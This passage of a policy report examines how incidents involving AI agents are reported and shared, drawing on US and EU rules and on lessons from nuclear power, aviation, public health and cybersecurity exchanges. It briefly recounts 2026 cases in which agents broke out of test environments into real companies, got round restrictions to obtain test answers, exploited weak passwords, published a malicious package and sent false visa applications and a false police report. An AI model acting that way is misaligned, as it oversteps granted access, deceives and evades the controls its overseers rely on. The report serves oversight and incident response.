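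On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the trigger is an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The incident need not cause harm, and the practices also cover near misses. However, the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker planted the instruction, so an agent that breaks into a company after reading a malicious web page falls outside the definition, even though the company would need a warning just as much.

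Practices 8 to 10 deal with reporting. Under practice 8, developers and testers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its real target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the incident responders there, and lessons with model developers, evaluation companies and infrastructure providers along the value chain. Under practice 9, the agencies ask organisations that have met their legal duties to also report incidents and near misses voluntarily to units at NIST and the NSA, and to explain the agent's behaviour as well as the damage. Practice 10 recommends telling the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

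Sharing along the value chain is a fairly good fit for the tests that Irregular ran. A developer that followed practice 8 would tell Irregular about the open internet connection, and Irregular would tell its other clients. But a developer that used a different testing company with the same fault would still depend on a public statement. An opinion article in TechRadar objects that the practices address only organisations that train, test or deploy agents, when none of the organisations hit in 2026 was training or testing one at the time. This objection seems only partly fair, because practice 8 does ask developers to contact the organisations that were hit. However, the practices don't advise those organisations on what to do with the message.

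The White House has used much stronger language. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its tasks include reviewing how agencies hear about AI failures and recommending improvements, and it must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Later in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip to the police, the Force declared that companies had to report any security incident immediately and repair the damage. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, it called this a national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that its source report does not specify how anyone would monitor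 compliance.

In an interview on 17 October, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, said that establishing a reporting process was a central priority and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The earlier statement had presumably not made reporting mandatory, then. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report agents that break out of their tests. The demand therefore looks like political pressure rather than a binding rule. Companies may well comply anyway, since few AI developers will want a public dispute with the White House.

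Clayton did say that the process should let companies as well as federal agencies identify potential harms and coordinate their responses. If the Force designs the process this way, companies will receive information as well as supply it. MeriTalk describes a related NIST road map, drawn up after a workshop with more than 400 participants. Under it, NIST would study what information organisations need to share about AI incidents and set up a community to exchange lessons. The road map has no deadlines.

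### Warning customers under NIS2

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, goes further than any of the AI laws in requiring organisations to warn others who might be at risk. Article 23 requires the organisations it covers, such as energy suppliers, hospitals and cloud providers, to report significant incidents to a national response team or authority. An incident can count as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage to others, even if it has not yet done so.

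Article 23 also gives a company two duties towards the recipients of its services. Where appropriate, it must tell them about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt the service. If they are potentially affected by a significant cyber threat, it must tell them how they can protect themselves and, where appropriate, what the threat is. A recipient can be entitled to this second kind of notice without having suffered any damage.

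The words "where appropriate" give companies a good deal of discretion. The duty also covers only a company's own customers, so an organisation with the same weakness but no contract has no claim to a warning. If an AI agent breaks into a cloud provider, the provider must consider whether to warn its customers, but Article 23 places no equivalent duty on the developer that released the agent to warn other possible targets.

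### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September.

Arnold and Llerena show why this is plausible. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got past their restrictions to obtain the test answers. That might count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might also simply have used every available means to complete the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability and was probably not designed to elicit that kind of deception. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at one company is much less serious than mass injury, although the skills involved could matter for both.

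The definition is also hard to apply, because often only an investigation can settle whether an agent hid its actions or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to report only once it knows this, when the purpose of reporting is to find it out.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, but it is less clear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta observe that the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it led to none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance says that cybersecurity breaches count, but it is not binding. Article 2(8) may also exempt the breach, because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, though it was enough to prompt questions,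 and had opened an investigation by mid-October.

It is uncertain whether NIS2 covers Hugging Face. If it does, Hugging Face may have had to tell its customers about the breach, including OpenAI, the company responsible for it. But the warning would have been about the security of Hugging Face's platform, so a customer would have thought to change its passwords before it thought to check its own agents. OpenAI reacted to Hugging Face's public notice in much the same way.

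Lower reporting thresholds would not have required an earlier warning in this case. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, by 25 July under the EU code's five-day limit and by 4 August under California's general deadline. A report could have given an authority more detail than the public had.

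A reporting deadline could have made a difference in the Medicare portal case. OpenAI knew by 12 August that the agent had entered the portal, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, on 10 September. If the incident had met California's definition, OpenAI would have had to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, two weeks before it told Services Australia. A 72-hour rule would have widened that gap to 26 days. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government, which could then have told Australia, but the statute requires neither step.

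### Authorities hear, but other developers seldom do

GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The American state laws do not either. No binding rule in the table requires a developer to tell a competitor about an incident, even if the developer knows the competitor has the same flaw.

Customers are somewhat more likely to be informed under Article 20 of the AI Act and NIS2, as are testing and infrastructure companies under the voluntary American practices. These rules and practices all follow existing business relationships, which makes sense because a company knows its customers and suppliers, but they leave out the owners of similar targets.

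An authority could fill this gap by turning reports into warnings. CISA already does something like this with cybersecurity reports. Chris Butera, a CISA official, said in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) that the agency uses the reports to identify new campaigns and "warn potential targets". Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to inform vulnerable companies about AI incidents in a similar way. They also point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. That would help the US or Australian government, for example, and companies there would benefit if their government passed the warning on.

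The evidence from 2026 does not offer much support for relying on reports alone. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to publish the post that prompted Anthropic's search. If OpenAI had sent the same information only to the AI Office, Anthropic would have had to wait for someone there to recognise that it was relevant to other developers and tell them.

### How wide should the triggers be?

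GovAI recommends that governments expand mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators, rules on what data developers must keep, and trials of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report candidly. Finally, it recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix failures, and having someone check that they do so and ensure that the whole industry learns from them.

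Several of these recommendations would have helped in 2026. Better tracing could have shortened the time Hugging Face and OpenAI took to identify the attacker. Rules on keeping data would have mattered in cases that nobody discovered until months later. Only the final recommendation deals directly with informing other developers.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that sweeping incident-reporting requirements would burden developers and deployers and might produce little of value. He prefers a focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities, and adds that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned that trivial reports would make serious ones harder to spot.

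A 2022 US cybersecurity law gives some support to the concern about burden. It would make critical infrastructure companies report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and companies objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other requirements. The White House was still reviewing the final version on 11 November 2026. Resistance like this may keep a broad duty from protecting anyone for years, while a narrower one might already be in force.

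Arnold and Llerena reply that the burden of reporting depends on how much work each report takes as well as on what triggers it. If a report takes an hour to write, the law can require many and reserve narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. A developer could send a short notice during an emergency and the details afterwards, or combine less urgent events in a periodic report. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, or that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed.

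The fear of too many reports seems exaggerated for actual incidents. Developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, or seven or eight a month. Even the higher estimate in the TechRadar article would mean only about 20 a month over the same period, which a small team could read. Near misses are harder to judge, because every test environment with a badly configured connection might produce one, and a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could find many. A sensible compromise might be for developers to promptly report every incident in which an agent reaches an outside system, and to summarise near misses periodically.

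Widening the trigger would still do little for other developers unless whoever receives the reports had to pass something on. A law that kept California's narrow definition but required the agency to warn developers with the same flaw about each qualifying incident would help them more, at least on the rare occasions when it applied, than a law that required reports of every near miss but no warnings.

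## Central bodies that pass warnings on: aviation, nuclear power and public health

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread their instruments much as the Ohio operators had, and their mistake badly damaged the reactor core. By then engineers at three organisations had understood the danger, but nobody had warned the plants.

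The American nuclear industry responded by setting up a central body that uses one plant's report to warn the others. Aviation and public health have such bodies too. These bodies collect reports, pick out the few that matter to other organisations, analyse them, issue warnings and sometimes check that the recipients acted.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

The valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. If the valve fails to close, water and steam escape and the pressure falls, but the water level in the tank can rise. Operators who have learned to watch that level may conclude that the reactor has too much water and turn down the emergency pumps, even though it is losing water.

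Operators at Davis-Besse interfered with the pumps, but their plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power and they blocked the leak after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the leak went on for more than two hours, and operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

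Several people could have prompted a warning in the meantime.

| Who had the information | When | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock & Wilcox, supplier of both reactors | From September 1977 | Investigated Davis-Besse but sent customers no guidance on what operators should do |
| An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator | January 1978 | Pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake; the NRC did not notify other plants |
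| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | About February 1978 | Wrote internally that the same event at full power could uncover the core; the company did not act |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another electricity company | April 1978 | Sent an analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers |

Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either. It also trained some of Three Mile Island's operators under contract, but its simulator could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, so the trainees never practised the situation its own engineer had worried about.

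The NRC collected a huge number of reports from plants but had no systematic way of searching them for dangers that several plants shared, and its main offices exchanged little information. It labelled problems that affected many plants "generic", and could then license an individual plant without waiting for them to be solved. The NRC could therefore postpone dealing with a problem because it was widespread, even though that was the best reason to warn people about it.

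A warning would also have had trouble reaching the operators at Three Mile Island. Analysts without a nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants. Summaries sometimes took several months to reach the right person, and the reviewer in the training department often took several more to read them. Operators had one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. If Babcock & Wilcox had written to its customers in the autumn of 1978, the operators on duty in March 1979 might still not have heard about it.

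Both the supplier and the regulator had investigated the first event, and individual engineers had drawn the right lesson from it. But nobody was responsible for sending that lesson to the other plants and making sure it reached their control rooms. The failure to act on it contributed to an accident that cost an estimated $1 billion to $1.9 billion.

### The nuclear industry's clearing house

The commission called for systematic analysis of experience at all plants and an international network to get the information quickly to "affected parties", as quoted in a good-practice guide from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and by 1981 it was running a programme for this purpose. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982) describes how the programme worked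 in its early years.

Plants already had to send event reports to the NRC. Participating companies now sent INPO a copy at the same time, so it did not have to wait for the NRC to process them. Each company also named someone to answer INPO's questions, and INPO asked companies to post urgent news on a computer network that the other members could read. If INPO heard of an important event that was not on the network, it first asked the plant to describe it there. If the plant did not intend to, INPO asked permission to post a preliminary notice itself. A plant could therefore presumably delay the first warning, at least on this network, by refusing permission.

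An experienced reviewer then judged whether each report was significant, possibly significant or not significant. A second reviewer independently read every formal event report that the first had rejected, and INPO closed the case only if both agreed. This second check was sensible because analysts would soon discover a false alarm but might never notice a missed warning. INPO also looked for recurring events that seemed minor on their own, which could include, for example, nine stuck valves at one supplier's plants.

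When the reviewers found a significant event, INPO sent plants a short report and began a deeper analysis. It expected about 3 to 4 per cent of events to reach that stage. If the analysis showed that other plants needed to act, INPO issued a Significant Operating Experience Report, which explained the underlying problem and recommended a response.

Central screening avoided a lot of duplicated work. According to NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and each company would otherwise have needed a large staff to review them. If there were 3,000 reports, INPO's estimate would leave 90 to 120 for detailed analysis. INPO also checked whether a supplier or the regulator was already dealing with an event adequately, to avoid repeating their work.

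The NRC told companies that took part that they were still responsible for judging which events applied to their own reactors, informing the right staff and acting on recommendations. INPO's recommendations described what a plant should achieve and left the company to decide how, because two plants with the same weakness might need different repairs.

INPO's process ended with feedback from the plants on what they had done and a periodic review of whether the whole process worked. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators formed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, has a more demanding process. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that members are expected to carry out the recommendations in these reports, and that visiting teams from other operators evaluate the results. WANO's ordinary event reports are advisory, but members are still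 expected to review the lessons and act on those that apply.

A warning can reach a plant and still have too little effect. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Plants had known for years that leaking acid could corrode steel. An NRC task force concluded that the regulator, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on earlier experience. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* records that the industry began a joint programme on the reliability of materials after the discovery.

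Countries report to each other through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs separate systems for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. A country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join the power plant system. National bodies can then filter reports and send on only those with lessons for other countries.

Nuclear emergencies are reported separately. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, a country must promptly notify, directly or through the IAEA, any state that a release of radiation may affect. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* expressly excludes those duties from its guidance on learning from experience. The separation makes sense because a neighbouring country needs to know about a radioactive cloud within hours, whereas an operator elsewhere may have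 months to retrain its staff. AI incidents are harder to separate into emergencies and lessons. When models were escaping from Irregular's test environment, the contractor's other clients needed both an urgent warning and the lesson from the incident.

### Aviation's parallel channels

Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made a similar mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United's internal reporting had worked well, but it had no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

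The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA handed its operation to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator.

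Suppose a pilot nearly taxis onto an active runway because a new sign points the wrong way. No collision occurs, and perhaps nobody else notices, but the pilot reports it to NASA. An analyst reads the report within a few days, looking first for urgent hazards, and may phone the pilot to clarify the sign's position. If other pilots have complained about the same junction, the analyst can combine their reports. Staff then remove details that would identify the people involved and add the report to a public database.

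If the hazard looks urgent, ASRS also sends an alert to whoever can remove it, which in this case would be the airport and the FAA. They can replace the sign and warn arriving crews through the normal notices to pilots. Crews elsewhere may read about the event in a monthly newsletter and look more carefully at their own airports. ASRS cannot order anyone to change a sign, or even to reply, so it depends on more powerful organisations to act on its warnings.

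By 2023 ASRS had received more than two million reports. Many concerned events that caused no harm, and Wei and Heim note that the system has produced information unavailable from other sources. The FAA itself oversees at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including technicians, dispatchers and flight attendants. It also requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions. Voluntary reporting therefore supplements compulsory reporting by covering smaller events that the people who know about them might otherwise not report.

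EU Regulation 376/2014 covers both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed professionals must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to report to the authority. A separate EU list names the types of event, from fuel leaks to loss of separation between aircraft, so a pilot doesn't have to judge whether the outcome was serious enough to report. The regulation also requires organisations to set up voluntary channels for anything not on the list.

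An employer that finds an actual or potential risk must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, as a rule, final results within three months. It must also monitor whether its corrective action works. National authorities enter the reports in a European database that authorities in other member states can search. A national authority that spots a danger of interest to others must pass it on as soon as possible. The EU AI Act creates no equivalent database for other countries' authorities and no duty to look for dangers that countries share.

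Aviation regulators can issue an airworthiness directive when a warning has to lead to a repair. The FAA does so when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law. The directive also applies to airlines that have never had the problem, but it does not cover a competing manufacturer's aircraft unless the regulator finds the flaw there too.

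Directives can still contain the wrong remedy. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add flight manual instructions for responding if a faulty sensor made the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the deaths to 346. The directive was prompt and legally binding, but it relied on pilots to deal with a dangerous design in the few moments available.

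### Warnings between countries about disease

Public health authorities have to share information between governments, but no international body can order a country to cooperate. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, therefore set out when a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an event and when WHO may tell everyone else. An older version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In late 2002 a new disease, SARS, began spreading in southern China, but WHO received no official report until February 2003. In 2005 governments adopted the present Regulations, which cover any dangerous event, including one with an unknown cause.

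National officials who learn of such an event ask four questions:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It should assess urgent events within 48 hours, so a notification can take about three days after the national authority learns of an event. Smallpox and a few other diseases require notification even for a single case. Officials who do not know enough to answer the questions can consult WHO confidentially.

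Unlike the AI laws, this test can require a report before anyone has suffered much harm. An unexpected infection that is likely to cross borders must be reported even if nobody has died. The test also covers whether the danger could reach others, which California's definition of a critical safety incident does not.

WHO can use a country's notification to check the event and offer help, but it generally needs that country's agreement before sharing the information with other governments. The main exceptions apply when WHO has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease has spread between countries, when control measures are unlikely to succeed or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out, or when travellers or goods require immediate international controls. In these cases, WHO must consult the country but does not need its consent. WHO normally informs governments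 through a secure website and can warn the public separately.

Governments also have reason to report outbreaks themselves because WHO can learn of them from news reports, laboratories or other countries. WHO must then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share the information with other countries. A government that stays silent may therefore lose its influence over what other countries first hear.

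That influence doesn't protect a country from what other governments do next. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO, only 15 days after doctors had taken the earliest sample then known to contain it. WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and other countries soon followed. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

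The restrictions also did less to contain the variant than governments might have hoped. Dutch health officials later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had told WHO. South Africa suffered much of the immediate harm because it reported first, although it was not the only country with cases. The Regulations require governments to justify scientifically any measures that seriously disrupt travel, but WHO cannot force them to lift a ban. A testing company that is the first to admit a fault could similarly lose customers to competitors with the same fault.

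### How much credit reporting deserves

Flying and nuclear power are much safer than they were in the 1970s, but reporting systems are only part of the explanation. The TWA crash that led to ASRS also led the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Engines, navigation, collision-avoidance equipment and training also improved over the following decades, so nobody can work out from the fall in crashes how many ASRS prevented.

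The same is true of INPO. Besides running SEE-IN, it evaluated plants and worked on training, and Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* attributes much of its influence to those activities and to the cooperation of senior executives. The NRC also changed after the accident, and its action plan included an office to analyse data from plants and recommend action to the rest of the agency. Because so many reforms happened together, it is not possible to tell from the fall in accidents how much each one contributed.

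The number of reports is not a good measure of safety either. A rise may mean that more things are going wrong or that people are more willing to report them. Wei and Heim cite somewhat better evidence from a study which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average when states made companies report breaches to the state attorney general. However, the suggested explanation is that companies became more careful because they feared the regulator. If so, the fall does not show that other companies learned from the reports.

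The case for a central body therefore rests mainly on individual failures, such as Davis-Besse and the United flight, in which someone had a useful warning that others did not receive. These cases are persuasive evidence of how a central body could help, but they cannot show how often it would have changed the outcome.

### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described each system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They set out to inform American policymakers and did not calculate whether AI incident reporting would be worth its cost.

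Their most useful finding for AI is that industries usually need one system for learning from incidents and another for making companies answer for them, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes and a regulator that promises never to punish anyone cannot enforce much. In most of the industries, a regulator receives the compulsory reports, and other bodies tend to run the learning systems. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 partly follow this pattern, since neither agency that receives the reports regulates AI developers.

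A trusted host does not guarantee that companies will take part. The US rail regulator copied ASRS, including NASA as host, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and are already reluctant to share technical details. Several aviation programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. A reporting system for AI incidents would probably have to show its members fairly soon that they receive useful warnings in return for their reports.

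A handful of companies build the most capable models, so an AI centre would not initially have INPO's problem of several thousand reports a year. Its main contribution would be to find out which other organisations were exposed, because it could phone every major developer in a morning but not every company that uses their models or has weak passwords.

For those larger groups, the pesticide system is probably a better model than nuclear power. Poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several levels of government each hold part of the information, and local bodies pass reports up to state and national ones. Warnings about AI could travel down a similar chain, with a central body informing cloud providers and cybersecurity agencies, which would then inform their customers and contacts. Each link adds delay and needs someone responsible for it. Such systems can also become untidy, as in American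 cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

Collecting reports from several sources can also fill the gaps that any one source leaves. One study estimated that the FAA's various channels captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that had also come from other sources. Reports from testing companies, cloud hosts and affected organisations might fill similar gaps for AI, where developers missed some of the 2026 incidents for months.

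**Models change quickly.** A reactor operates for decades, so a lesson that takes INPO six months to analyse will still be useful to other plants. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then, so a detailed finding about how one version behaves could be out of date before a central body finishes its report. A lesson about a contractor's internet connection would last longer. INPO's practice of sending a short notice first and the analysis later seems even more important for AI than for reactors.

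Repairs are less certain too. Wei and Heim note that software companies can often patch a security flaw, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from a model. A plant can confirm that it has replaced a valve, but a developer that has retrained a model can rerun the failed test a thousand times and still not know how the model will behave under slightly different conditions. The check at the end of the process would therefore have to continue after the repair.

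AI has no generally accepted way to classify or investigate incidents, and two companies may describe the same behaviour in different words. INPO's reviewers could compare one stuck relief valve with another because the part had a name and a known function, and EU aviation law lists reportable events. A central body for AI could start with observable facts, such as whether a model reached an outside system, what permissions it had and which contractor ran the environment. Those details would have been enough to connect the cases at Irregular before anyone agreed on why the models acted as they did.

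The four questions about disease would also work fairly well for AI incidents. By 24 July 2026 Anthropic knew that its models had broken into real companies through a contractor's environment. The event was unexpected, and other developers were likely to be exposed because the contractor had other clients. The answer to two of the questions would therefore have been yes, however serious the damage was thought to be. With a 24-hour deadline, a central body would have heard by 25 July, two days before Anthropic told Irregular and four days before Irregular contacted OpenAI. It could then have asked Irregular for its client list and warned all the clients at once.

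**No power over all recipients.** The FAA can require every American airline to act on a directive, and the NRC can order changes at every American plant. No comparable body can order all AI developers to make a repair, even within the US. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a US agency this power. Developers would report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

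Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that it did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. This is an attractive way to include near misses, because it defines incidents by what the developer had claimed instead of by a list of types of damage. For example, if the developer had claimed that a model could not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, a demonstration that it could would count as an incident.

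However, Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models and only suggests that it could extend to internal use. The regime would have to cover training and testing to be much help with break-ins like those of 2026. An American agency would also have no authority over a developer in China, and might need another government's help to reach the owner of a vulnerable website in Australia.

International public health has worked under similar limits for decades. An AI body could copy public health's rule that the reporter normally controls who hears the details, unless the danger has already spread or the reporter cannot contain it. If developers agreed, the body could also visit them to check what they had done, as WANO does with its members. At the least, it could ask each recipient of a warning to reply within a few days that it was unaffected, had fixed the problem or was still investigating.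 There are so few leading developers that it would soon be obvious which had not replied.

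## Direct exchange between companies

A company that discovers a danger can warn its competitors, suppliers and customers itself, without relying on a regulator to do so. Sometimes one security chief phones another. To share warnings and lessons regularly, companies set up information exchanges, whose members follow agreed rules. The rules have to cover who can join, how members submit a warning, who screens it, which members receive it and whether they report back. Cybersecurity has had such exchanges for more than 25 years, and AI companies are now trying to build their own.

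### Sector exchanges in cybersecurity

In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged the operators of banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure to form information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Financial companies opened one the following year, and health care, electricity, aviation and many other sectors now have their own. Many ISACs charge their members a fee.

Suppose a bank finds that a fake invoice has installed spyware on an employee's computer. It sends the file to its ISAC through a members' portal, usually with the option to stay anonymous. An analyst checks whether the attack is new and whether other banks are likely targets, then sends members an alert with a label that limits how far they may share it. The other banks search their systems for the file. If three of them find it and tell the ISAC, the analyst can send a second, more urgent alert that describes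 what the attacks had in common.

An accountancy firm that received the same invoice would not get either alert. It might hear days later, if the ISAC told another sector's centre or if the firm used the same security supplier as one of the banks.

ISACs are organised by sector, which suits AI incidents poorly because any kind of business can have the weak passwords that Claude exploited. To warn everyone with the same weaknesses, Anthropic would have had to contact many ISACs, most of which have no AI developers as members. ISACs are still probably the best existing way to reach the owners of similar targets, because they are already in touch with thousands of security teams that no AI developer has dealt with.

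### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs an exchange that works mostly without analysts. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) started in 2016, and participation is voluntary and free. A participant's computer sends an "indicator", such as the internet address behind an attack, and AIS distributes it to the other participants, whose software can block that address at once. Participants include companies, public bodies, foreign partners and some ISACs, which can pass indicators on to their own members.

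AIS has three collections of indicators: one for federal agencies that sign a joint agreement, a public one for all participants, and one for companies that sign a further agreement with CISA.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

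| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation and the volume of shared items fell at different times, apparently for different reasons. Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but volume fell by only 18 per cent. In 2022 only 15 more left, but volume fell by over 90 per cent, mainly because one federal agency that had shared about nine million items stopped sharing. SC Media reported that the agency stopped because of security concerns. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants mainly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping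 contributors, The Record reported in 2024.

The recovery in 2024 was no more secure, because one cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. If it left, AIS would return to roughly its 2022 level. CISA has since begun work on a new recruitment strategy that includes measures of quality.

A large volume of shared information does not show that the information is useful, either. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made only limited progress on the quality of threat information in 2019 and 2020, while AIS was growing. For the later review, the inspector general approached 135 participants, and only ten replied, none of them a federal agency. The private participants who replied described the service as useful and effective, but satisfied users were probably more likely to answer.

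AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The law behind it was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and CISA had not decided by then whether to keep the system long term. CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plan to shut AIS down and would finish weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026.

AIS would suit some of the information about an AI incident. When Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, an indicator containing the package's name would have let every participant block it within minutes. But an indicator could not easily have conveyed what other developers needed to know about Irregular's test environment, because a person has to read that kind of message and work out whether it applies.

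### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the safety and security of their most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried it out.

Members can share three kinds of information under the agreement. The first is flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as a prompt that gets round its safeguards. They can also share threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their own tests, preparing for incidents and finding weaknesses in their own systems. The Forum says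 the narrow scope brings together the technical teams who can use the information.

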